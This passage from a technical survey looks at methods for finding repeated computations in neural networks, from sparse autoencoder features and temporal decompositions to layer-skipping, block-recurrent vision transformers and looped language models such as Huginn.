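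Testing whether a recurring motif marks the text or the operation requires passages in which the two vary separately. For example, 36 + 59 and 28 + 47 have different digits, but both need a carry from the units to the tens. The sum 36 + 51 looks almost the same as 36 + 59 but needs no carry. A motif that marks carrying should appear in both 36 + 59 and 28 + 47, while one that marks the text should appear in both 36 + 59 and 36 + 51. Running an untrained network on the same sums would provide a further check, because any motif it shares with the trained network can't depend on training.

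Wu and colleagues didn't run such a test, but they did intervene on the chunks they found, which is relevant to part of the objection. Their intervention, called grafting, overwrites the network's state with a recorded chunk and lets the network continue from there. In the small network, grafting in the state recorded for a different letter changed the next prediction as expected.

They then trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN and moved both to a new word, ABCDLMN. Whenever one network read D, the researchers replaced its state with the one that normally leads from K to L. That network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the other, while changing the input instead did not help. Some of the gain was built in, since the researchers chose a state that produces the right letter. Even so, the recurring state controls what the network predicts next.

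In LLaMA-3, grafting the state for "cheese", "cake" or "cheesecake" made the model more likely to write about that food. Setting the same neurons to zero could stop the model from using the word, even after prompts that encouraged its use.

So the network does use the chunks. But grafting in a "cheese" state has much the same effect as putting the word "cheese" in the prompt, and provides little evidence that a procedure recurs. To show that one does, an experimenter would have to graft a state from one problem into another with different content and find that it transferred the operation but not the content. For example, grafting a "carry" state from 28 + 47 into 36 + 51 should change the answer from 87 to 97.

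### Tests that vary the wording

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, varied words and reasoning separately, although they tested individual features rather than stretches of activity. They picked the 100 features that differed most between reasoning text and other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This alone activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

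For the features that passed, a language model wrote new counterexamples. Some were passages without reasoning that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but did not activate the feature. No feature met the researchers' standard for tracking reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders might capture cue words more readily than reasoning. Suppose a cue contributes a vector of length 1 along a single direction, while the reasoning contributes a vector of the same length spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. A sparsity penalty that shrinks every value by 0.3, and sets smaller ones to zero, leaves the cue at 0.7 and removes nearly all of the reasoning. They prove that, in an idealised model, the surviving part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A motif search over sparse features could therefore miss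 a repeated operation because the autoencoder had already removed it.

Averaging activations over longer stretches of text seems to help sparse autoencoders find features that represent more than surface wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained them on activations from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of features, 34.8% stood for a meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard autoencoder trained on single tokens.

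Wang and colleagues also looked for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. A writer can backtrack without using a cue word such as "wait", or use the word in another sense, as in "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed the cue words, their averaged version still found 66% of the cases, while both autoencoders trained on single tokens found fewer than 5%. This is the best evidence so far that activations carry a signature of an operation across different wordings. The signature seems to spread over many tokens, which favours comparing windows rather than points. But averaging discards the order within each span, so the result doesn't show that the same sequence of states recurs.

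### The same computation early and late in a text

Even if the network repeats an operation, the two occurrences may look quite different. Lubana and colleagues measured activation statistics and found that they drift with position, and these measurements offer a way to judge how serious this problem is for motif search.

Their measure of intrinsic dimension compares vectors at the same position in different texts, after scaling each to length 1:

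effective dimension = 1 / average of cos²(x, x′)

A dimension of 4 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.5 between vectors from two texts, and a dimension of 16 to about 0.25. Since this dimension rises with position, vectors from different texts become less alike at later positions. A search with one distance threshold will therefore find matches more easily near the beginning of texts than later on, even if the network does the same computation in both places. Autocorrelation also changes with position, so two windows can differ in how fast the states move as well as in where they lie.

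The previous 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance, but some of that would be expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the models measured, each vector has 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector's variance. The measured figure is far higher, so context can easily outweigh the current operation in any comparison.

A simplified calculation shows how this can mislead a search. Suppose each vector is the sum of a context part of length 2 and an orthogonal operation part of length 1, so context makes up 80% of the squared length. Two tokens with the same operation but unrelated contexts then have a cosine similarity of 1/5 = 0.2, while two with the same context but unrelated operations have a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. A nearest-neighbour search would therefore always pick a token that shares only the context over one that shares only the operation.

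Subtracting one overall mean doesn't remove the effect of context, because each passage has its own context. Z-normalising every window would remove any part of that effect that stayed constant within the window, but context also changes as the text goes on. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem during training by running the model on each span separately, with the position numbers reset and no attention to neighbouring spans. That makes spans easier to compare but removes any earlier information that the operation needs.

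### Separating context from news

Lubana and colleagues instead try to remove the context after the fact. Their Temporal Feature Analysis describes each activation as

x(t) ≈ D(z_p(t) + z_n(t))

where D is a learned dictionary of directions, z_p is a predictable code and z_n a novel one. An attention layer builds the predictable code as a weighted average over the codes of earlier tokens. A sparse autoencoder then describes what remains. The current token helps set the attention weights, so "predictable" here means that the past can account for something, not that the tool forecast it.

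After training on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, the tool reconstructed activations from web text as accurately as the best standard sparse autoencoder tested, with an error of 0.139 for both. The predictable part supplied about 80% of the reconstructed vector's length but on its own explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. Much of the predictable part must therefore be a component that changes little, while the novel part captures most of the variation.

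The predictable and novel codes also capture different timescales. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slow and fast halves and measured how well each code reproduced the pattern of similarities in each half, with 1 as a perfect score. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow half and 0.18 on the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard sparse autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow half and 0.54 on the fast half.

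To test the predictable code on event boundaries, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and label where each event began and ended. Predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while novel codes and codes from standard autoencoders showed little similarity even within events. In other stories, standard autoencoders grouped tokens by word instead, putting together occurrences of "and" from different parts of a story.

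This is useful for dividing a text into parts, but it isn't motif discovery. Tokens within one event are close together, and motif search excludes most such pairs as trivial matches. The method also tends to make the predictable codes of adjacent tokens similar, because they are averages over almost the same past. Finding a motif would require showing that a later event resembles an earlier one, with different events in between.

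Garden-path sentences come closer to a test that changes the wording but keeps the structure. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" as a unit, then discover that "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with 50 plain counterparts, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within each subject, verb and object phrase, then measured how similar the phrases were to one another.

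In the predictable code, these similarities were almost the same in both kinds of sentence, but in the novel code and the standard autoencoders they varied widely. The predictable code therefore seems to preserve a grammatical relation even when the wording is misleading. However, each pair of sentences shares most of its words, and the test compares phrases within a sentence rather than the same operation in two unrelated texts. A transformer can't revise the vector for "man" after processing "the boat", so that vector can at most leave both readings open.

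In a further experiment, word meanings gave the model little help. The researchers assigned ordinary words such as "apple" and "car" to the nodes of a small graph and gave the model the sequence of words from a 500-step random walk between neighbouring nodes. The predictable code recovered the layout of the graph, which the model could only have learned from the order of the words. When the researchers replaced the final token's representation with that of another node, the next-word predictions changed as the graph required for four of the nine nodes. No other code they tried allowed this. The result is still evidence about a regularity in the input, but the model had to infer that regularity and then used it to predict the next word.

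For motif search, both parts of the split activations have drawbacks. Searching the predictable part will mostly return passages with a similar context. The novel part excludes that context, but its code groups tokens largely by word, as a standard autoencoder's does, so many matches will be repeated words. The split also assumes that novel parts at different positions are independent, which would be false of an operation that unfolds over several tokens. It worked less well deep in the network. About 81% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable part no longer dominated.

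### Newer methods and the share of the document

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) built time into the autoencoder itself. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained a fifth of the features to take similar values on neighbouring tokens. When they joined unrelated texts end to end, these features switched at the boundaries.

In one of Bhalla and colleagues' examples, some features in Gemma-2-2B rose and fell once for each answer option as the model read a multiple-choice biology question. A motif search would probably report this recurrence as a clear pattern, but the question's layout repeats at the same interval. Attributing the pattern to how the model weighs answers would require testing whether it persists when the same options are presented in continuous prose. Bhalla and colleagues also found features that stayed active after the text had moved to an unrelated subject, so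 earlier text can affect what a search finds in a later passage.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of on adjacent tokens. If so, training features to change smoothly across tokens may hide some of the events that a motif search is meant to find.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) provide the clearest measurement of how much persistence comes from the document. They measured how long the signal in a feature's direction lasted after the feature fired, first in ordinary documents and then in sequences of sentences drawn from different documents, which keep the grammar within sentences but break up the subject matter. The signal faded faster in the mixed sequences in both models they tested. Earlier features helped reconstruct later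 activations only when both came from the same document. Part of the persistence along the token axis therefore depends on the document staying on one subject.

Luo and colleagues let each feature learn its own timescale:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activation on the current token, h(t) is a running average, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average fades. Most features were fast and responded to the current word, often a noun. The few slow ones fired relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, and their running averages tracked the text's topic. The method adds about 16,000 parameters, compared with about a billion for Temporal Feature Analysis. It also reconstructed activations more accurately than Temporal Feature Analysis in the paper's comparison.

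With λ = 0.99, a single activation still has 82% of its initial weight in the running average 20 tokens later. Averaging alone therefore makes two ten-token windows that start 20 tokens apart similar, and the usual rule would allow them to match because they don't overlap. A search over these running averages would need a much wider gap between windows, or it could use the activations a(t) instead, which carry nothing over from earlier steps of the autoencoder.

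## Do successive layers repeat a computation?

Along the token axis, a repeated phrase can create a motif. A series along the layer axis follows a single token through the network, so any repetition in it has to come from the layers. Researchers have suspected since 2016 that layers repeat their work. In this idea, called iterative refinement, successive layers improve one estimate instead of each doing a different job.

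The idea comes from residual networks, or ResNets, which classify images. Like a transformer, a ResNet adds each layer's output to a running vector. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) cites two experiments that did not fit the usual view of deep networks, in which every layer makes the description it receives more abstract, turning edges into shapes and shapes into objects. In the first, removing almost any one layer from a trained ResNet did little harm, while removing any layer from VGG, an earlier network without the running sum, raised its error on a ten-class task to about 90%, which is chance. In the second, shuffling the layers of a 110-layer ResNet increased the error only gradually.

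A ResNet has several stages, and the vectors keep the same size within each. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first layer of a stage makes a rough estimate of some features and the remaining layers refine it. Every layer's value for a feature should then be right on average:

average of (a(k) − A) = 0

Here a(k) is the feature's value after layer k, and A is the value it is converging to. In a test on 5,000 images and a 50-layer ResNet, the average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer. This agrees with refinement, but the test may be easy to pass. A is unknown, and the obvious substitute is the stage's own final output. Even a random walk has errors that average zero and shrink over time when they are measured against its own end point, because fewer steps remain.

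Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explained why training might produce refinement. If each layer adds only a little, then

final loss ≈ loss at layer i + the sum of F(j) · g(j) over the layers from i onwards

F(j) is the vector that layer j adds to the running vector, and g(j) is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the running vector would raise the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it tends to make each layer add a vector that points against the gradient. The measured cosine between F and g was negative in every layer, and more negative in higher layers. But it was only about −0.1 in the last layer of a 110-layer ResNet, so most of what that layer added was at right angles to the gradient.

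Jastrzębski and colleagues also noted that a truly iterative procedure has to apply the same function at every step, and they tested whether ResNets could do this. They ran the last layer of a trained network 20 extra times. The activations exploded until they scaled down the layer's output. Accuracy on borderline images then rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the test set went up. They also trained a 110-layer network whose upper layers in each stage shared their weights. It did worse than a 38-layer network with a similar number of parameters until they gave each repetition its own normalisation settings, which made the function depend on the step number again.

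### Three claims under one name

"Iterative refinement" can mean that vectors change little from layer to layer, that the estimate of the output steadily improves, or that successive layers apply the same operation. Only a repeated operation would be a motif of computation, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for small changes.

Estimates can improve from step to step even when the steps don't repeat the same calculation, as two ways of calculating the square root of 2 (about 1.4142) show. Newton's method starts at 1 and repeatedly replaces x with the average of x and 2/x, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. The other method starts at 1 and adds the stored numbers 0.4, 0.01 and 0.004 in turn, which gives 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414. The changes shrink and the estimate improves in both series, but only Newton's method repeatedly applies the same calculation to its last result.

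Shuffling the steps cannot tell these methods apart, because the stored numbers have the same sum in any order. A ResNet that still works after its layers are shuffled may therefore just be adding independent contributions. Copying one step over another does distinguish the methods. Replacing "add 0.01" with "add 0.4" changes the result to 1.804, whereas any of Newton's steps can replace any other. Omitting a step also distinguishes them. The remaining stored numbers stay the same, but if Newton's method skips its first step, the next one adds 0.5 instead of subtracting 0.083.

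### How much each layer changes the vector

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined several Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly on school mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors of neighbouring layers often had a cosine similarity close to 1. This says little about what the layers do, because residual addition and the shared offset already make the vectors alike. The researchers therefore measured what each layer adds, relative to the vector it receives:

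relative size = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖ / ‖h(t, l − 1)‖

The size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream stayed fairly constant through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. A growing residual stream would make later additions relatively smaller, but only gradually, so it does not explain the sudden drop. The relative size of later additions fell less in the Qwen 3 models, and the 32-billion-parameter version seemed to use all its layers.

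The direction of an addition matters too. If the stream holds (3, 0), adding (1, 0) strengthens what is there, adding (−1, 0) erases some of it, and adding (0, 1) writes something new. The cosine between the addition and the stream is positive in the first case, negative in the second and zero in the third. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine began near zero, was mostly positive for a few layers, and then stayed mostly negative until the middle, where it abruptly became positive. A layer a third of the way up therefore tends to erase, while one two-thirds of the way up tends to amplify, so it is unlikely that all the layers repeat a single operation. Some of the amplification may only be growth in the offset that all tokens share.

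The first layer often does not refine its input. When *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) fed random tokens to GPT-2, the average vector became about 11 times longer in the first layer and 110 times longer by the last. The original token vectors had a cosine similarity near zero with the vectors at every later layer.

### Whether the output estimate steadily improves

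The usual way to read an intermediate estimate is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the vector from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the last:

p(l) = softmax(Norm(h(t, l)) W)

Norm is the model's final normalisation, and W contains the weights that turn the last vector into a score for each token. The result is a set of next-token probabilities for every layer. Csordás and colleagues compared these with the model's actual output using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, and the overlap between the five most likely tokens. On both measures, the layers' predictions started to approach the final prediction around the middle of the network, near the depth where the additions shrank and began to amplify.

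Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located these changes more precisely in the Qwen 2.5 models. In the 64-layer base model, on school mathematics, the additions began to amplify at layer 46, but the KL divergence fell to half its maximum only at layer 57, and the overlap passed 0.3 at layer 59. By this reading, the estimate improves mostly in about the last tenth of the network rather than steadily. The lens is also unstable. In a 28-layer reasoning model, the divergence fell to half its maximum at layer 20 on one task, layer 24 on another and layer 1 on a third.

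The lens can give a poor reading even when a layer's estimate is good. The weights in W fit the coordinates of the last layer, so if a middle layer represents the answer in a different direction, the lens won't detect it until a later layer moves it to the direction W uses.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that suit the context. On multiple-choice questions, the models identified the possible answers in the first half of the network and chose one in the second. The estimate improves with depth here, but the two halves perform different operations.

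### Leaving layers out

Csordás and colleagues tested whether layers build on one another by running each prompt twice, once normally and once with a layer skipped, so that that layer's input passed through unchanged. They measured how much each later layer's addition changed, as a share of its normal size, and kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts.

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B considerably changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, even though the layers there were just as important for the output probabilities. The second-half layers therefore seem to work largely independently, much as the stored numbers each add their own part of the square root. In Newton's method, by contrast, skipping a step changes all the steps after it.

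This test would not detect a slow iteration. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, skipping one makes the remaining gap and each later step only about 11% larger. The small effects in the second half are therefore compatible with a slow iteration, but are not evidence of one.

The researchers also skipped layers only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because a layer can affect later tokens only through the layers above it. But Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so a layer just past the middle still has almost 40 above it that could use its results. The second half seems to work mainly on the prediction for the current token. A motif along the token axis in those layers is therefore more likely to reflect the prediction of the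 next word than an intermediate result that the model will use later.

Hu and colleagues found the same weak influence of late layers in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found it in protein models too, though less clearly in ESM3. Qwen 3 32B was the exception among the models Csordás and colleagues tested. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and a single layer, around the 40th, then passed on most of what they had gathered.

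*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes a known weakness of skipping experiments. Later layers can compensate for a missing one, so an unchanged output does not prove that the skipped layer did nothing. However, compensation would change what the later layers add, and Csordás and colleagues measured those additions and found small changes. Compensation therefore does not easily explain their result.

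### Do harder problems use more repetitions?

Some questions require the same operation several times. To name the capital of the country where an author was born, a model has to look up the country and then look up its capital. A transformer layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so if the second look-up depends on the result of the first, it has to happen in a later layer. Questions with more steps should therefore use more layers.

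Csordás and colleagues measured this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e(l) for later tokens:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. Four layers of importance 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, and the reverse order gives 3. The score did not rise with the number of look-ups in a question or with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, but the tests used only 20 examples at each level.

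A separate test on an arithmetic problem replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, including the tokens for later steps of the calculation. If the model had worked through the steps in order, those tokens should have stayed important into later layers than the others.

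Hu and colleagues also found no significant difference in depth between ordinary Qwen models and versions trained for long written reasoning, so they attribute the trained versions' better reasoning to longer text. If a procedure repeats while a model reasons, it may be better to look for it along the generation axis than across layers.

However, the transformer design allows successive layers to carry out successive steps of a computation. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used more layers, and the effect was stronger in a network that reuses its weights. In pretrained language models, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that the order of the layers matters more for mathematics and reasoning than for tasks about meaning. Order would not matter if the layers only made independent additions, so at least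 some layers must use the results of others. The same study found that the middle layers are somewhat uniform but not redundant.

### What deeper models do with their extra layers

If layers repeated one operation, a deeper model might repeat it more often. Csordás and colleagues compared the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's vectors from the shallower model's. The best matches lay along a diagonal, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. They concluded that the deeper model does the same kind of computation in smaller steps.

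*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports similar stretching in small transformers trained on artificial data. In theory, the task takes seven steps of belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages between variables. Transformers of various depths showed the same trend in similarity between layers, spread over however many layers each had.

The diagonal suggests that a model goes through a sequence of different stages, and that extra layers divide these stages more finely rather than repeat them. Neighbouring layers may then do similar work, but distant layers need not. A search across models should therefore compare layers by relative depth, because the same processing takes more layers in a deeper model.

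### Repeated blocks in vision transformers

The best evidence for repeated operations comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as tokens. When researchers compare every layer's activations with every other layer's, the similarities form a few distinct groups of neighbouring layers. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, asked whether the layers in a group also do the same thing. Their block-recurrent hypothesis says that a few shared blocks, each applied several times, can reproduce the activations of every layer:

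average over images of ‖f_ℓ(x) − (B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B_1^(n_1))(x)‖ ≤ ε

Here f_ℓ(x) stands for the activations after layer ℓ for image x. Each B is a block with its own weights, and B_1^(n_1) means that block 1 runs n_1 times in a row. The runs add up to ℓ, so the imitation takes as many steps as the original. The number of blocks, k, must be much smaller than ℓ. To imitate a 12-layer network, block 1 might run seven times and block 2 five times. Any network satisfies the formula if the tolerance ε is large enough, so the hypothesis is informative only when ε is small.

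Jacobs and colleagues use a max-cut algorithm to decide where one block ends and the next begins. It tries every way of cutting the stack into k runs of neighbouring layers and keeps the one with the highest sum of average similarities within runs. Suppose four layers are to be cut into two runs. Layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do layers 3 and 4, and all other pairs have 0.2. Cutting in the middle gives each half an average similarity of 0.95, counting each layer's similarity of 1 with itself, for a total of 1.9. Cutting after layer 1 or layer 3 gives 1 + 0.62 = 1.62, so the algorithm chooses the middle.

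They then trained a surrogate, a stand-in network made of shared blocks, to match the activations of DINOv2, a vision transformer, at all 12 layers. To compare the two networks, they trained simple readouts on the frozen activations of each. For classification, the readout was a linear probe, which assigns a class from a weighted sum of the activations.

| Model | Distinct blocks or layers | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth-estimation error |
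|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6% | 0.648 |
| Surrogate | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0% | 0.618 |
| Surrogate | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6% | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6% | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base (the original) | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 0.578 |

A copy with two blocks recovered 96% of the original's classification accuracy, and one with three recovered 98%. The copies did less well at segmentation, which labels each part of an image, and at estimating distances. On both tasks, every copy did worse than the small version of DINOv2.

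Jacobs and colleagues also tested the original network by replacing up to three of its layers with copies of others. The network stayed accurate when the copy came from the same block, but its accuracy collapsed when the copy came from a different one. This is the copying test that distinguishes Newton's method from the stored numbers, and it is stronger evidence than the table because it uses no surrogate.

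This evidence is inconclusive, though. Layers in the same block are also closer together, so a gradual change in what layers do could produce part of the difference. Comparing a swap between layers 1 and 7, which share a block, with one between layers 7 and 8, which do not, would help separate the effect of blocks from the effect of distance. If the network also tolerates losing a layer, a harmless replacement would preserve accuracy even if it performed a different computation. A failed swap does not prove that two layers do different things, either. They may perform the same operation in different coordinates, or the copied layer's output may be too small or too large relative to the vector at its new position.

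### What a successful imitation proves

A shared block can imitate seven layers even if those layers perform different computations, because one fixed rule can imitate any sequence of rules as long as no state repeats. In the earlier series 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 5, 1, the rule alternates between doubling and adding 3. A single look-up table (1 → 2, 2 → 5, 5 → 3, 3 → 6, 6 → 5) still reproduces the first six values. It fails only after the second 5, which leads to 1 instead of 3.

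In a deep network, states are unlikely to recur because the vectors grow and change direction from layer to layer. These differences in its input could in principle let a shared block perform a different computation at each depth. However, the block is about as large as one original layer, so it is too small to store seven unrelated layers. Its success therefore shows that the layers have a lot in common, but not that they all apply the same operation.

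Jacobs and colleagues also applied a small learned adjustment to each block's outputs that depended on which layer the block was imitating. They acknowledge that this makes the surrogate non-autonomous. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points when they added the adjustment, so most of the imitation does not depend on it.

A more serious difficulty is that the surrogates reconstructed untrained vision transformers better than trained ones. Untrained layers have separate random weights and have learned no procedure to repeat, so how easy a network is to copy depends partly on its architecture. Training also affects this. Networks that randomly dropped layers during training had more similar layers and were easier to copy, while a network that began to memorise its training images became harder to copy.

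Accuracy is also a blunt measure of how many distinct operations a network has. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) trained a single shared block to match only the final output of DINOv2. The block reached 79.4% accuracy, or 94% of the original, so a second block adds little to the share of accuracy recovered, though the comparison is rough because the training goals differed. Accuracy rose to 83.9% when the feed-forward part could vary with depth by mixing eight sets of weights in different proportions. Much of what one fixed block misses therefore seems to be computation specific to certain depths. Even so, the dominant set of weights in the mixture changed only a few times over the 12 steps. The training goal did not require this, so it supports the idea that the network computes in a few phases.

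Evidence from the weights of ordinary transformers is also mixed. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that, in a small Llama-style model, the weights of neighbouring layers resemble each other on the side that connects to the residual stream. The layers therefore read from and write to similar directions, but they could still compute different things from what they read.

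Growing vectors can also make a network look as if it corrects its own errors. A disturbance of fixed length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle, so as the vector grows, its direction can move back towards its normal path without any layer correcting the disturbance. Jacobs and colleagues saw this kind of return after adding a small random vector at one layer of a larger DINOv2. They interpreted it as self-correction, but vector growth could also explain it.

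### One linear rule for all layers

Instead of training a shared block, researchers can fit the simplest possible shared rule, a single matrix A that turns each layer's vector into the next:

h(t, l + 1) ≈ A h(t, l)

Dynamic mode decomposition approximates the Koopman operator, which describes non-linear dynamics through a linear rule acting on functions of the state. Kayal and Dashti (2026) applied it to seven Qwen and Llama models in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*. For each of 57 exam subjects, they fitted one matrix to all the layer transitions of 100 questions.

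In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix predicted the next layer's vector with an average error of 18.4% of the vector's length. The matrix explained about 99% of the variance across most of the middle of the network, but only 73% in the last step and none in the first.

Most of the 99% comes from the residual connection, so it is weaker evidence for a constant rule than it looks. Kayal and Dashti also tested the prediction that the vector does not change. On five subjects, its error was 24.5%, compared with 19.0% for the fitted matrix. They define the variance explained in a step as 1 minus the squared error, so predicting no change with an error of 24.5% already explains 94% of the variance. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) found something similar with another measure. The relation between successive layers was almost perfectly linear, but it became much less linear when the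 researchers subtracted the previous layer's vector, leaving only what the layer had added.

Jacobs and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear rule to vision transformers and found that its eigenvalues were close to 1. Eigenvalues are the factors by which the rule stretches or shrinks vectors along its characteristic directions. A rule that changes nothing has eigenvalues of exactly 1, so this result too mostly reflects how little each layer changes the vector's direction.

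Kayal and Dashti predict each step from the true previous state, so errors never build up. A good score under that condition can be misleading. When Jacobs and colleagues trained their surrogate only in this way, it reached 3.9% accuracy when it ran on its own outputs. Training it on its own outputs raised accuracy to 72.7%.

The fitted matrices contain information about the subject. Kayal and Dashti compared the matrices' dominant directions and found that a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad field 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. They did not check whether each subject's average activations, which contain no information about how one layer leads to the next, would predict the field as well. They also did not compare their fit with one that uses a separate matrix for each layer, which would show whether the rule is constant. Dhor and Chen made that comparison with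 a different kind of fitted rule and found that separate rules for each layer fitted better.

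## What do networks that really reuse their layers show?

Nobody knows in advance whether the layers of an ordinary transformer repeat a computation, so a search that finds no repetition may have missed it. Looped models can test the search method because they apply the same layers several times in one forward pass. Their update rule certainly repeats, so a sound method should find the repetition.

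### How a loop is built

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its layers form three groups. The two layers of the prelude turn the text into vectors. The four layers of the recurrent block then run r times, and the two layers of the coda turn the result into next-token probabilities:

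e = P(x)

s(0) = random numbers

s(i) = R(e, s(i − 1)) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s(r))

Here x is the text, s(i) holds the vectors of all the tokens after loop i, and P, R and C are the prelude, block and coda. Huginn has eight layers, but with 32 loops, the average in training, it is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep.

The prelude's output e enters the block again at every loop, which is called input injection. Newton's method for the square root of 2 likewise uses the number 2 at every step. Without injection, the input may not affect where the state ends up. For example, if a block halves its state and adds e at every loop, the state approaches 6 when e is 3 and 10 when e is 5. If the block only halves its state and receives the input just once, as the starting value, the state approaches 0 for every input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a general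 version of this. For almost all weights, a loop without injection has only isolated fixed points, so the input can at most determine which of them the state reaches.

For a given text, e stays constant, so each loop applies the same rule to the state left by the previous one, as in an autonomous map. The rule is the same only from loop to loop, because the four layers inside Huginn's block have different weights. Any repetition should therefore appear at intervals of four layers.

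### A settled block traces a cycle

When the whole block reaches a fixed point, the state still changes from layer to layer. Suppose a block has two layers, one that halves the state and one that adds 3. Starting from 0, the values after successive layers are 0, 3, 1.5, 4.5, 2.25, 5.25 and so on, approaching a cycle that alternates between 3 and 6.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, prove that this holds for any block. If X is a fixed point of a block with layers B_1 to B_k, then

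B_k(… B_2(B_1(X))) = X

Applying B_1 to both sides and writing Y for B_1(X) gives

B_1(B_k(… B_2(Y))) = Y

So Y is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. Repeating the argument gives every layer its own fixed point.

The recording interval therefore determines what a motif search can find. A recording taken after every layer contains a nearly perfect motif, but one taken once per loop becomes flat as the block settles, and z-normalising its windows would magnify the tiny movements that remain.

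### Four models over 128 loops

Blayney and colleagues tested whether real models settle in this way. Ouro, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), loops its entire stack and is trained on the task at the output of every loop. The retrofitted Llama is an ordinary pre-trained model whose middle layers other researchers turned into a loop. *Parcae* (2026) constrains the injection weights to stop the residual stream from exploding.

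| Model | Layers in prelude, block and coda | Usual loops in training | Input injection | Result over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Drifts |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |

The researchers gave each model 256 random examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and ran it for 128 loops. They treated each layer's state in the last loop as its approximate fixed point and measured how far the earlier states lay from it:

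‖h(l, r) − h(l, 128)‖

h(l, r) is the residual stream after layer l in loop r. Three of the models approached their end points within the first few loops. A random walk also reaches its end point, but after 24 loops it would still be about 90% of its initial distance away. Ouro never settled, although its change from one loop to the next also became small. Shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence. For example, the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shrink toward zero, but the sum grows without limit.

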